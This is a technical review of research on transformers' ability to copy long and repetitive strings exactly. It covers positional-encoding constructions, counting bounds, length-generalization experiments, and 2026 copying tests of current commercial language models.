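| Source offset | Remainder, period 3 | Remainder, period 5 | Score for target 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1 | −2.19 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | −2.19 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | −1.81 |
| 12 | 0 | 2 | −1.50 |
| 22 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The scores don't depend on which tokens stand at these offsets, so repetition can't cause confusion. The tokens already copied can't cause confusion either, because their offsets are all smaller than the target's.

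The same lookup also determines when the model stops. After the model has copied a source of L tokens, the target is offset L + 1, where the end-of-input marker is. The final layer of weights maps that marker to the end marker. A model with periods 3 and 5 can therefore copy every string of up to 13 tokens, since the end-of-input marker is then at offset 14 at most.

Copying fails predictably on longer strings. If the source is 20 b's, for example, the end-of-input marker is at offset 21 and has the same remainders as the b at offset 6. After five letters, and again after 20, the lookup is tied between writing b and stopping. Ties between two b's are harmless because both give the same letter.

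Adding primes extends the range quickly. The product of the seven primes from 2 to 17 is 510,510, so seven clock hands are enough for any string of up to 510,508 tokens. For a maximum length N, Guo and colleagues' construction needs about log N / log log N heads, a width that grows at the same rate, and a number of bits that grows only as log log N.

Low precision suffices because the largest prime is small. Neighboring positions on a 17-step clock remain distinct after coarse rounding, whereas on a single clock with 510,510 steps they would be almost indistinguishable. The design also uses rounding to make attention retrieve a single token, like a program's memory lookup, instead of blending several. It multiplies the scores by a factor so large that the softmax weight of every wrong token rounds to zero and the weight of the right one is exactly 1.

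The construction assumes that every position comes with exact remainders. Guo and colleagues obtain them from small counters, one for each prime, that advance with each token and reset when they reach the prime. A counter that resets at 17, for example, never gets large enough to stop advancing. The position encoding therefore supplies the counter that a transformer otherwise lacks. Current practice is similar, since widely used software for RoPE also computes the angles separately and more precisely than the rest of the network.

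The design also depends on markers that never occur in the source, and real requests often lack such markers. Someone who asks for the third paragraph of a contract, for example, provides no start marker to measure from, so the model would first have to find where the paragraph begins and ends.

### Counting the possible outputs

A different kind of limit comes from counting. Under greedy decoding, a model gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, so it can't have more outputs than distinguishable inputs. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, turned this observation into a formula. They let the prompt be any m vectors of d numbers, whether or not these correspond to real tokens. If each number lies between −r and r and the model can't detect differences smaller than ε, the number of possible outputs is at most

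(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

For example, suppose each vector has two entries with ten distinguishable levels each. This gives 100 possible vectors and a million possible prompts of three vectors. If the vocabulary has ten tokens, the million outputs could include every sequence of six tokens, but at most 10% of those with seven tokens and 1% of those with eight. The length limit is proportional to the length of the prompt, and beyond it the share of sequences that prompts could produce falls by a constant factor for each extra token.

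Sampling tokens at random doesn't avoid the limit. If a model produces a sequence more than half the time, each token in it has a probability above one half given the tokens before it, so greedy decoding produces the same sequence.

Meyer and colleagues tested the formula with a method from Kuratov and colleagues. They froze a pretrained model, adjusted the m prompt vectors to make it write a given text, and checked whether the output matched exactly. With one to five vectors, success was common up to a certain text length and rare soon after. This limit grew almost in proportion to m, as predicted, and was higher for passages from books than for random tokens. For seven models, the basic formula put the limit 8 to 20 times too high. Better estimates of which vectors the models use, and of how unevenly these are divided among possible next tokens, reduced the gap to a factor of about 5 to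 11.

This bound doesn't rule out copying. A prompt that contains a string of n tokens is at least n tokens long, and longer prompts allow more distinct outputs. As long as the model can tell the vectors of its tokens apart, there are enough distinguishable prompts for each string to produce its own copy. The bound does limit how much text a model can reconstruct from a short compressed prompt.

Meyer and colleagues also derived a limit that holds for prompts of any length, and they use it to explain failures of copying. Under this limit, any given transformer has a finite number of possible outputs in total, so almost all sufficiently long strings are impossible for it to produce. The result requires a much stronger assumption. They treat the prompt as a distribution of vectors in which each token has equal weight, and assume that the model can distinguish only finitely many such distributions.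 Changing one token in a million moves only a millionth of the weight, but an exact copy has to reflect that change.

The assumption therefore excludes much of what exact copying requires. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is not trivial and show that a weaker one would be enough. Guo and colleagues describe one version of it as insensitivity to a limited number of duplicated or deleted tokens, similar to what they proved for long runs. This insensitivity follows from the arithmetic at least for those runs in the models their theorem covers.

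### Why the proofs don't conflict

The table lists what each result assumes. "Exact" means that the proof ignores rounding.

| Result | Layers | Position encoding | Width | Arithmetic | Strings | Has to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching n-grams works | 2 | Hard-ALiBi | grows with the logarithm of the length | few bits suffice | without a repeated n-gram | no |
| One head fails | 1 | any shift-invariant kind | any | exact | all binary strings of up to 5 symbols | no |
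| Positions from RoPE work | 2 | RoPE with chosen angles | constant | exact, with growing parameters | all binary strings up to a chosen length | no |
| A grid works | 1 | 2D-RoPE | constant | exact, with growing parameters | all binary strings up to a chosen length | no |
| Long runs fail | any number that is small for the length | none, or a distance term that becomes constant | any | few bits, rounded sums | long runs of one token | yes |
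| Remainders work | 2 | rotated values with prime periods | grows more slowly than the logarithm of the length | few bits suffice | all strings up to a chosen length | yes |
| Outputs are limited in number | any | any | fixed | fixed | all outputs for a given prompt length | not relevant |

Jelassi and colleagues prove that a transformer with Hard-ALiBi can copy strings without long repeats, ignoring whether it stops at the end. Guo and colleagues' proof that copying fails also covers Hard-ALiBi, but it considers the most repetitive strings possible and requires the model to stop. The same model can satisfy both theorems if it copies random text almost perfectly but runs past the end of a long row of dashes.

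The other apparent conflict is about length. When the context has a single fixed length, Guo and colleagues show that a simple circuit can copy, because the position of the copy marker determines which source token to read. They also cite proofs by Huang and colleagues and by Li and Cotterell that no fixed transformer of the kinds studied in those papers can copy strings of unlimited length. The constructions that work for every string fall between these two cases. One set of parameters handles every length up to a maximum, and a higher maximum requires a different model.

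Something in the model has to grow with the maximum string length, because copying by position requires a different label for every position, and labeling N positions takes about log₂ N bits. The RoPE construction keeps the width constant, so it must store the extra information in finer numerical differences, which is why exact arithmetic matters there. The design with prime periods spreads the information over several coarse numbers, and its width times its precision grows roughly as log N, which is about the minimum possible.

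That minimum is 19 bits for half a million positions. The vectors in a current language model have thousands of entries of 8 or 16 bits each, so a position label fits easily. The proofs do not establish whether a model trained on ordinary examples will learn to compute such a label.

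## Do models trained on short strings learn to copy longer ones?

Length generalization is correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. Researchers test for it because different copying rules can give the same output on short strings, and longer strings help tell the rules apart.

A model trained on random strings of up to 50 letters could learn the distance between a letter and its copy for each of the 50 lengths. It would then make no mistakes in training but have no distance to use for a string of 51 letters. It could instead learn context-based copying, which fails on repeats, or position-based copying, which works at any length for which it can compute the positions.

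| Rule learned from short strings | Longer random strings | Longer repetitive strings |
|---|---|---|
| A separate distance for each length | fails | fails |
| Matching the last few tokens | mostly succeeds | fails |
| Matching indices counted from a marker | succeeds | succeeds |

Testing on longer random strings can rule out separate distances, but it barely distinguishes matching from indexing. Distinguishing them requires test strings that are both long and repetitive.

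### Predictions from small programming languages

Researchers predict whether transformers will generalize to longer inputs on a task by trying to solve the task in a small formal language whose operations resemble a transformer's. Weiss and colleagues designed the first such language, RASP. Veitsman and colleagues explain that RASP is too powerful to give good predictions, because its programs can relate token indices in ways that real transformers cannot. Zhou and colleagues therefore proposed a restricted version, RASP-L, and conjectured that transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs on tasks that a short RASP-L program can solve at every length. Their copying experiments fit this conjecture, since small transformers had trouble with longer strings when symbols repeated.

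C-RASP, by Yang and Chiang, also limits arithmetic and the use of positions. Its programs mainly count how many earlier tokens meet some condition and compare the counts. Huang and colleagues added a few conditions that depend on position, such as what the preceding token is.

With these additions, a program can copy a string of distinct tokens. If the current token is 7, the program counts how often each token in the vocabulary has come right after a 7. Only one token has a count above zero, so the program outputs that token next. This is the induction circuit written as a program. Repeated tokens make it fail in the same way, by producing tied counts. Huang and colleagues proved that no program in the extended language can copy all strings with repeated tokens.

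Huang and colleagues proved that, under an idealized mathematical model of training, a transformer generalizes to longer inputs on any task that has such a program. The theorem applies to transformers without position encoding and to those with absolute position encoding, which gives each position its own vector. The evidence for the converse is experimental: transformers failed to generalize on tasks that have no such program. For RoPE, the evidence in both directions is experimental.

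The favorable prediction applies only to strings without repeated tokens, so it covers very little real text. Such strings can't be longer than the vocabulary, and almost any English paragraph contains *the* more than once.

### Fine-tuning on up to 100 tokens

Veitsman and colleagues tested these predictions on the pretrained version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. This model uses absolute position encoding, so fine-tuning it only on inputs of up to 100 tokens would not have updated the vectors for later positions, and it might have failed on longer inputs for that reason alone. The researchers therefore shifted the positions in each training example by a random amount, so that fine-tuning covered all 200 positions needed in the test.

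The model copied strings of distinct tokens perfectly on inputs of 101 to 200 tokens. On strings with repeated tokens, its accuracy fell in both the forward and backward directions. The researchers reported only runs in which the training loss had converged to zero, so these models had learned the short strings. They treated any accuracy below 100% as a sign that the learned rule was flawed.

The predictions also held for several retrieval tasks, including two that involve finding the token next to one occurrence of a repeated token. After fine-tuning, the model could do this in longer inputs for the first occurrence, but not reliably for the last. A first occurrence is easy to mark because no equal token comes before it, whereas a model that reads from left to right cannot tell, when it reaches an occurrence, whether another will follow.

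### From 50 letters to 1,000

An earlier experiment by Jelassi and colleagues seems to contradict the prediction about repeated tokens. They trained their models on random strings of up to 50 letters until all of them copied these perfectly, then tested them on strings of up to 1,000 letters. The transformer with Hard-ALiBi copied even the 1,000-letter strings almost perfectly, although strings that long must repeat many of the 26 letters dozens of times.

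The other position encodings did less well. Accuracy fell gradually with ALiBi and NoPE, and both did far better than RoPE. Jelassi and colleagues suggest that longer inputs change RoPE's rotations more drastically than the other two encodings. In the same test, the accuracy of state-space models dropped to zero soon after the strings passed 50 letters.

The two results don't contradict each other, because a C-RASP program has to copy every string, whereas the experiment used random ones. As described earlier, the Hard-ALiBi model matched about five letters, and only about 4% of random 1,000-letter strings contain any five-letter run twice. A rule that matches five letters would therefore copy at least 96% of them. The high score at 20 times the training length shows that this rule extends to longer strings, but it doesn't show that the model can copy every string.

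A related test isolated the lookup step. The model received a string, then a short run of letters from it, and had to write the letters that followed that run. Transformers trained on strings of up to 30 tokens lost only a little accuracy on strings of up to 100.

More repetitive training data can discourage matching, but it doesn't by itself produce a rule that works at any length. The small transformers that Wen and colleagues trained on uneven two-symbol strings learned to copy repetitive strings of up to 100 symbols, the longest in their training. None generalized to longer strings, whether they used RoPE, ALiBi, NoPE or a mixture of RoPE and NoPE.

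The attention patterns of a RoPE model suggest why. When Wen and colleagues gave the model a string longer than those in training, its attention to the markers around the source and the copy became patchy once the copy passed the longest training length, and then broke down. The model could therefore no longer track its position and could only match context.

### Failures within the training range

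If models fail to copy long strings only because they weren't trained on them, training on longer strings should fix the problem. Guo and colleagues trained models from scratch on strings of 1 to 2,000 lowercase letters. One tenth of the strings were random, one tenth repeated a single letter, and the rest consisted of blocks of identical letters, with average block lengths from 1 to 301.

They then tested three kinds of strings: random letters, blocks averaging 101 letters, and one letter repeated throughout. They used teacher forcing, which means they scored each prediction with the correct text so far in the input. This would hide the effect of early mistakes on a per-letter score, but it doesn't change exact match under greedy decoding, because a model that makes every prediction correctly this way would also have produced the correct text by itself.

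The table shows the share of exact copies at about 1,993 letters, just inside the training range, averaged over three training runs. The sinusoidal encoding, from the original transformer, adds sine and cosine waves to each token's vector. The last row shows a smaller model with rotated values, which has two layers instead of the six in the other models.

| Position encoding | Random letters | Blocks | One repeated letter |
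|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 75.0% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| RoPE | 97.2% | 80.9% | 25.7% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 92.7% | 12.2% |
| Hard-ALiBi | 100.0% | 21.5% | 5.6% |
| Sinusoidal | 96.9% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Rotated values | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Training on strings of the right length was not enough for any of the five standard position encodings. Hard-ALiBi differed most clearly between the two kinds of string, scoring perfectly on random letters and poorly on blocks, as expected of a model that copies by matching a few letters. RoPE and ALiBi did much better on blocks, so they must have used some information about position. The changes of letter in a block string also serve as landmarks, so a model only has to keep track of its place from one change to the next. A string of one repeated letter has no landmarks, and the only difficulty is stopping at the right point.

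Scores varied widely between runs. RoPE's score on one repeated letter had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points, which was larger than its average.

These failures probably occurred because training didn't find a good rule. The impossibility theorem from the previous section doesn't explain them. It doesn't cover three of the five encodings, and even for NoPE it guarantees failure only for runs far longer than 2,000 letters.

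The comparison with rotated values isn't entirely even. Training of the standard models began to wind down once their loss had stopped improving for 12,500 steps. The value-rotation model trained until its loss was close to zero, and in the run that Guo and colleagues plot, the loss dropped only after a plateau. Some of the standard models might also have improved with longer training. However, the standard models had twice the width and three times as many layers as the value-rotation model.

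### Rotated values, trained

The value-rotation models follow the remainder-based design from the previous section. The four heads in the first layer have periods 5, 7, 11 and 13, whose product is 5,005. The second layer has no position encoding. The researchers fixed the periods, but the models had to learn how to use them from examples.

| Length of string | Random letters | Blocks | One repeated letter |
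|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,008 to 5,000, average | 98.0% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 5,008 | 0.35% | 25% | 3% to 91%, depending on the run |
| 5,008 to 10,000, average | under 0.001% | under 0.1% | 2% to 42%, depending on the run |

These models generalized to 2.5 times the training length because longer strings contained little that was absent from training. A clock hand with period 13 has only 13 positions, and all of them occur even in short strings. Going from 2,000 letters to 5,000 adds new combinations of these hand positions. With an ordinary position encoding, the longer strings would contain positions or distances that never occurred in training.

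The collapse is good evidence that the models had learned to use the remainders. In a string of 5,008 letters, the first letter and the 5,006th have the same remainders, so a model that relies only on remainders confuses them. When all the letters are identical, as in the example of the 20 b's, this causes an error only if the model confuses a letter with the end marker, so it can still copy some long strings of one repeated letter.

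Despite near-perfect averages, two of the three runs copied fewer than half of the random strings at one or more lengths between 2,008 and 5,000.

Guo and colleagues also trained a control model with the same periods but rotated the queries and keys instead of the values. Its exact-match score at 2,000 letters was zero for every kind of string in all three runs. On strings of one repeated letter, it got all 2,000 letters right but never wrote the end marker in the right place, a failure that also occurs in commercial models.

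The control model's other scores suggest that it had hardly learned to copy. It got about 99% of the letters right on block strings and about 5% on random strings. A model that always repeated the last letter would score about 99% and 4%. It would also reproduce a run perfectly and never stop, without using the source.

Moving the rotations from queries and keys to values therefore enabled the model to learn to copy within this amount of training. The control model might have learned with more training, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether attention scores with the same remainders could support copying at similar depth and precision. They also have not tested how rotated values affect tasks where the values must carry meaning, as in ordinary language.

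### Treating text as a grid

Wen and colleagues instead use 2D-RoPE, the encoding from the previous section that numbers tokens by row and column. If the source and its copy are on consecutive lines, the next token to copy is always at the same distance from the current position. Column 5,000 is new to a model trained on 100 columns, but RoPE depends only on differences between columns, and the difference needed for copying is the same as in training.

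The researchers trained small models on the uneven two-symbol strings of 1 to 100 tokens, with eight runs for each design. A 12-layer model with 2D-RoPE copied perfectly at up to 100 times the training length, or about 10,000 tokens. A one-layer model did so at up to 1,000 times the training length, or about 100,000 tokens. The researchers tested each run on ten strings per range of lengths, or 80 per design, so a perfect score in a range is still compatible with an error rate of a few percent.

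The shallower model probably generalized to longer strings because it had only one layer. An induction circuit needs two, so the model couldn't rely on matching context.

A theorem supports these results for one layer. Under certain assumptions about the prompt and the model, and for most random choices of the rotation angles, Wen and colleagues consider the parameters that minimize the loss on strings of up to L tokens, subject to a limit on the size of any parameter. If that limit is large enough, these parameters also copy every binary string of up to

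L^(√d / 2)

tokens, where d is the number of dimensions used for attention. With d = 400, the exponent is 10. The theorem describes the best possible fit to the training data, not whether training actually reaches it.

### Pretraining with 2D-RoPE

To test whether the advantage holds in a language model, Wen and colleagues pretrained models of 350 million to 1.4 billion parameters on web text. They used the architecture of the open model family Qwen3 and changed only the position encoding. They then fine-tuned each model on 200,000 examples of uneven two-symbol strings, with sources of up to about 1,000 tokens, and tested it on sources of up to about 8,000 tokens.

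| Parameters and pretraining tokens | Position encoding | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million, 7 billion | RoPE | 97.2% | 14.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 350 million, 7 billion | 2D-RoPE | 97.4% | 69.2% | 33.4% | 2.4% |
| 730 million, 15 billion | RoPE | 97.0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 730 million, 15 billion | 2D-RoPE | 99.4% | 74.6% | 12.8% | 0% |
| 730 million, 100 billion | RoPE | 99.6% | 29.2% | 0% | 0% |
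| 730 million, 100 billion | 2D-RoPE | 100% | 96.3% | 72.8% | 15.8% |
| 1.4 billion, 28 billion | RoPE | 99.6% | 26.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.4 billion, 28 billion | 2D-RoPE | 100% | 100% | 92.0% | 61.8% |

A larger model and more pretraining both helped 2D-RoPE overall, but neither helped RoPE at 4,000 tokens. The gains are much smaller than the factors of 100 and 1,000 in the small models. A pretrained model has many layers and has already learned from ordinary text to copy by context, which may compete with the new rule.

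Part of RoPE's weakness here may come from the length of the context rather than from copying. The models were trained with a context of 2,048 tokens, but a 2,000-token source and its copy take up about 4,000. The test therefore also measures how well each encoding handles contexts longer than those used in training.

The scores also depend on the learning rate used in fine-tuning, which the researchers chose to balance copying against general ability. At double that rate, the 1.4-billion-parameter model with 2D-RoPE copied 99% of the 8,000-token strings and lost about one point on common-sense benchmarks. The RoPE model of the same size still scored zero at 4,000 tokens, and its common-sense score fell from 45.9 to 36.8.

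At the chosen learning rate, 2D-RoPE did little harm to general ability. Its average on the common-sense benchmarks was one point below RoPE's in the smallest model and about one point above in the larger two. In the 730-million-parameter model with the most pretraining, its prediction loss on new web text was slightly higher than RoPE's (2.388 compared with 2.381).

Wen and colleagues also tested the models on a more practical task, converting a comma-separated list of measurements into a Python list. After fine-tuning on lists of 50 to 150 values, the smallest model with 2D-RoPE was perfect on lists up to three times as long. A model that alternated layers of RoPE and 2D-RoPE reached about the same length with lower accuracy, and one with RoPE alone barely generalized.

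### When there is no line break

2D-RoPE depends on the line break between the source and the copy. When the researchers replaced the line break with an asterisk, all the text fell on one row, the encoding became close to ordinary RoPE, and 2D-RoPE lost most of its advantage in length.

Their proposed fix, Auto-2D-RoPE, learns where rows begin. At each layer, the model computes two numbers between 0 and 1 from each token's vector, u and v, and uses them to place the next token:

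next column = u × column + v

next row = row + (1 − u)

If u and v are both close to 1, the next token goes one column to the right in the same row. If both are close to 0, it goes to column zero of a new row. The model can therefore learn to treat the asterisk as a line break. In the experiment, it again generalized to longer strings. It can also learn coordinates that aren't whole numbers and don't match any visible layout.

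Neither version has been shown to copy a source that spans several lines, such as a passage of code, and the proof for 2D-RoPE doesn't cover that case either. In these experiments, the source was a binary string or a list of numbers. Auto-2D-RoPE could in principle learn to ignore line breaks inside the source, but the model would have to distinguish them from the breaks that matter. Wen and colleagues leave larger training runs with Auto-2D-RoPE to future work.

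Other researchers have tried giving models more steps or explicit labels. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers repeatedly. Guo and colleagues cite Fan and colleagues, whose looped model runs its block n times to copy n tokens, so computation grows with the length of the string. They also cite Kraus and colleagues, who let a model that reasons step by step mark places in its text with signposts from a growing alphabet. Because each signpost can be different, this makes repetitive text more like text with distinct tokens, which is easier to copy.

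### Small models and large ones

Pretraining alone didn't remove the limit on repeated tokens in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, and it doesn't seem to in Qwen3-8B, a larger and more recent model that uses RoPE. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the same two-symbol strings they had used to train their own models, and it still failed to copy reliably.

However, the theory poorly predicts what large models do well without fine-tuning. Veitsman and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The models copied strings of up to 50 characters almost perfectly even when characters repeated, a task that is hard according to C-RASP. They did badly at finding the token next to the first occurrence of a repeated character, which is easy according to C-RASP.

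These results are compatible, because C-RASP predicts how models behave on strings longer than those seen in training. A string of 50 characters is short for a model trained on billions of documents. At such lengths, performance depends more on how often a task comes up in training, and ordinary text involves repeating a phrase far more often than looking up the neighbor of a first occurrence. The results from small models are therefore a better guide to failures on long, repetitive strings than to which tasks are easy for large models.

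For the largest models, it is also unclear which strings are longer than those in training. They train on very long contexts, but a long context need not contain a long exact copy. Veitsman and colleagues did not examine the pretraining data of the models they tested, and they leave open whether length generalization still matters when the training range is so large.

Guo and colleagues' results suggest that a large range is not enough, since models using each of the five standard encodings failed on repetitive strings no longer than those in training. But those models had six layers and were trained on between 2.5 and 5 million strings each. A model with many more layers and much more training could learn a better rule within its range.

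## How accurately do current language models copy long or repetitive text?

Leading models tested in 2026 copied random letters almost perfectly but often failed on repetitive strings of a few hundred to a few thousand symbols. All the strings were far shorter than the models' context windows. Wen and colleagues tested two-symbol strings, lists and repeated blocks between June 11 and 14, 2026. Guo and colleagues tested random letters and long runs of the same letter.

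| Text to copy | Models | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Two-symbol strings | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-plus | 128 to 4,095 symbols |
| Lists of measurements | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-plus | 200 to 500 values |
| Repeated blocks with random changes | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-plus | 1,000 letters |
| Random letters, blocks and single-letter runs | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.5 | 30 to 3,000 letters |

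Both teams gave each model 50 strings per condition, so a measured accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

### Two-symbol strings and lists

Wen and colleagues used two kinds of two-symbol string. In one kind, each symbol was an a with probability 0.95 and otherwise a b, so on average 19 a's separated one b from the next. They built the other kind by repeated doubling. Starting from a single symbol, they wrote the string twice in each round, with a random symbol in between:

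0 → 010 → 0100010 → 010001010100010

In the last string, the seven symbols 0100010 occur both before the middle 1 and at the end, so matching on the last seven symbols doesn't determine whether a model should write a 1 or stop. In a string of 4,095 symbols built the same way, matching on the last 2,047 symbols leaves the same ambiguity.

All five models failed on a substantial share of the strings. Accuracy fell as the strings got longer, often to well below 50%.

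The list test is closer to everyday work. Wen and colleagues simulated measurements from nine kinds of physical signal, such as a pendulum or a clipped sensor, and asked the models to convert the comma-separated values into a Python list. The values had two decimal places and repeated exactly every 2 to 10 entries. A list of 500 values with a period of 5 is the same five numbers written 100 times, and the main difficulty is stopping after the hundredth repetition. The models failed on many of these lists too. The small 2D-RoPE model that Wen and colleagues had fine-tuned on shorter lists did substantially better than all of these models.

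The researchers extracted only the letters or numbers from each answer before scoring it, so formatting errors such as a stray space or a missing bracket don't explain the failures.

### Repetition at a fixed length

Longer strings usually contain more repetition, so when accuracy falls on longer strings, the cause could be either the length or the repetition. Wen and colleagues separated the two by keeping the length at 1,000 letters and varying the repetition. They repeated a random block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 letters until it filled the string, then changed each letter with a fixed probability between 2% and 30%. With four-letter blocks, about 92% of the blocks stay intact at a 2% chance of change, and about 32% at a 25% chance.

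GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus all became less accurate as more blocks stayed intact, regardless of block length, so repetition reduces accuracy even when length doesn't change.

Two kinds of error could produce this result. A model may lose its place among identical blocks, which would be expected if it finds its place by matching context. Or it may keep its place but continue the regular pattern where the source departs from it. With a 2% chance of change per letter, a string has about 20 irregular letters, and replacing even one with the regular letter makes the copy inexact. The two errors can't be told apart from an exact-match score.

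### Runs of a single letter

Guo and colleagues told each model to output the text between a dollar sign and a full stop, character by character, and nothing else. They used strings of 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 lowercase letters. Some strings were random, some were made of blocks averaging about 100 identical letters, and some repeated a single letter. The models copied the random strings almost perfectly, but on long runs of the same letter they sometimes wrote far too much or stopped too soon.

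When Qwen3.5 had to copy 300 b's, it wrote 79,984 characters. At four b's per token, that is 19,996 tokens, so the model probably stopped only because the researchers had capped its output at 20,000 tokens. Kutomanov (2026) notes in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* that in another case it stopped after 224 of 300 identical characters.

Qwen3.5 also gave 112 empty answers, with 69 on single-letter strings, 43 on block strings and none on random strings. It had 250 attempts at each kind of string, so it copied at most 72% of the single-letter strings and 83% of the block strings correctly. An empty answer isn't a miscount, since the model never began the copy. Software can easily detect an empty answer, but an answer that is four letters too short is much harder to notice.

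The scoring was again lenient. If an answer had several lines, the researchers scored only the line closest in length to the source, so a model could add an introduction without penalty.

### How tokenization changes a run

Language models receive text as tokens, which can each contain several letters. Guo and colleagues give the example of o200k_base, an OpenAI tokenizer, which turns a run of 300 b's into 75 identical tokens of four b's each. To copy the run, a model has to write that token exactly 75 times, and each extra token adds four letters.

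A run of 302 b's becomes the same 75 tokens as a run of 300, followed by a shorter token, bb. The short token helps a little, because a model that has written it can safely stop. But the model still has to write it after exactly 75 tokens, which is as hard as stopping there in a run of 300.

Runs of repeated letters take fewer tokens than random strings with the same number of letters, because random letters rarely form long tokens. Runs are still harder to copy, which suggests that the main difficulty is repetition rather than the number of tokens.

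The model may also write the same letters using different tokens from those in the source. The tokens in the source and the copy then no longer match one to one, which could make it harder to copy by position.

But merged tokens can't be the whole explanation. In the two-symbol tests, Wen and colleagues chose symbols that each model's tokenizer represents as single tokens, and the models still failed on many of the strings.

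### Does reasoning help?

Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which they could use in a copying task to count the repeats in a run, divide the source into numbered pieces or check a draft. But they would still have to write the final answer one token at a time, and counting correctly, like copying, requires keeping track of their place in the source.

In tests by Wen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on many strings even with reasoning at its low setting. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus, with reasoning turned off, also failed on many.

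Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 to write lists in reverse order, with reasoning turned on throughout. They typically used 200 prompts for each length. Accuracy fell as the lists got longer in all three models, though Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than the other two. Reasoning may help a model stay reliable on longer lists, but it didn't stop accuracy from falling with length in these models. The result applies only partly to forward copying, which is easier for pretrained models.

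### How do errors build up with length?

Raju and Netrapalli propose that small inaccuracies in attention add up over the context, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. If every token instead had the same independent chance of being right, the share of exact copies would fall exponentially with length, which they found fits their data poorly.

In their model, the largest error during an answer is a vector with q components, where q is roughly the number of plausible wrong directions. Each component is a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σc, where c is the length of the task. The answer is correct if the vector is shorter than a threshold τ, which gives

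accuracy = γ(q/2, q / (2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where r = qσ²/τ² measures the noise relative to the threshold, Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. With q = 2, the formula simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (rc²))

The standard deviation grows in proportion to length because the text contains only a few kinds of token, and similar tokens produce similar inaccuracies, which add up instead of canceling out. If the inaccuracies were unrelated, the standard deviation would grow only with the square root of the length. Raju and Netrapalli report that this alternative fits about equally well, but with larger values of q that are harder to interpret. The good fit therefore doesn't establish how the noise accumulates.

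A third possibility is that models copy each token less reliably as the task gets longer. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports this for models transcribing long lists of decimal numbers into code. The accuracy for each number fell as the list grew, so the share of perfect transcriptions fell faster than it would have if errors were independent and occurred at a fixed rate.

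The table compares the three accounts. In each column, the model exactly copies 90% of 1,000-token texts. For illustration, the last column assumes that the error rate per token is proportional to the length of the text.

| Length in tokens | Independent errors, fixed rate | Accumulating noise, q = 2 | Error rate grows with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.9% | 99.99% | 97.4% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
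| 2,000 | 81% | 44% | 66% |
| 4,000 | 66% | 13% | 19% |
| 8,000 | 43% | 4% | 0.1% |

If noise accumulates, accuracy stays near 100% on short texts, then drops steeply and levels off as texts get longer. Testing a model only on short texts would therefore give almost no warning of the drop. With 50 strings per length, it is fairly easy to rule out independent errors at a fixed rate, but much harder to tell the other two accounts apart.

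Raju and Netrapalli had more data, about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks, including list reversal, arithmetic and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Their formula fit most tasks closely, but it overestimated Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on short lists and failed completely on one task until they modified the task.

The formula also leaves out repetition. It makes accuracy depend only on length for a given model and prompt, but in the test with repeated blocks, accuracy changed while the length stayed at 1,000 letters. The formula could account for this only if r or q depended on the string. This is plausible because a smaller inaccuracy can cause an error when many places in the source look almost alike.

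### Lost places and wrong words

All three accounts treat an answer as either right or wrong. Kutomanov instead examined what happened to each word. Models had to copy a text of random words while replacing some of them according to a list of rules. Software aligned each answer with the correct text so that one skipped line didn't make every later word count as an error.

The alignment separates three kinds of failure. The model can lose its place, by omitting or adding words. It can keep its place but apply a rule wrongly. Or it can apply a rule to a word that should have stayed the same.

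GPT-4o mini's largest problem by far was losing its place in the text. Only 67% of about 8.2 million word positions matched between its answers and the correct text. Where positions matched, the model made 95% of the required replacements correctly and wrongly applied a rule to only 0.7% of the other words. The 67% isn't typical of ordinary use, because the tests included texts and rules that made the answers break down completely.

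These figures come from 2,958 requests. The end was missing from 423 of the answers, and in 351 the model skipped ahead at least once. In 79 it went back and wrote an earlier passage again, and in 77 it repeated a line or a word hundreds of times.

These errors do not appear to be independent. A model that skips a paragraph may copy the rest perfectly, but if it starts looping, everything that follows can be wrong. Kutomanov also found that some requests were much harder than others of similar length, so errors cluster in particular answers. Amit and colleagues, whom Kutomanov cites, found in more than 50 models that errors spread through long answers. When 15% of the preceding part was wrong, only about half of what followed was correct.

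Kutomanov measured six more models: GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni and Nemotron 3 Ultra. All seven lost their place more often toward the end of an answer. Five also lost their place more often in longer texts, but length made little difference for Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite lost its place less often in longer texts. A single formula for the effect of length is therefore unlikely to fit every model.

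The models also differ in the length at which only half the positions in a copy match the original. For Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, this length is an estimated 8,758 words. Estimates for five of the others range from 13,515 words for GPT-4o mini to 84,432 for Nemotron 3 Ultra, but these go beyond the lengths measured. Matching half the positions is also a very low standard, since a single missing word makes a copy inexact.

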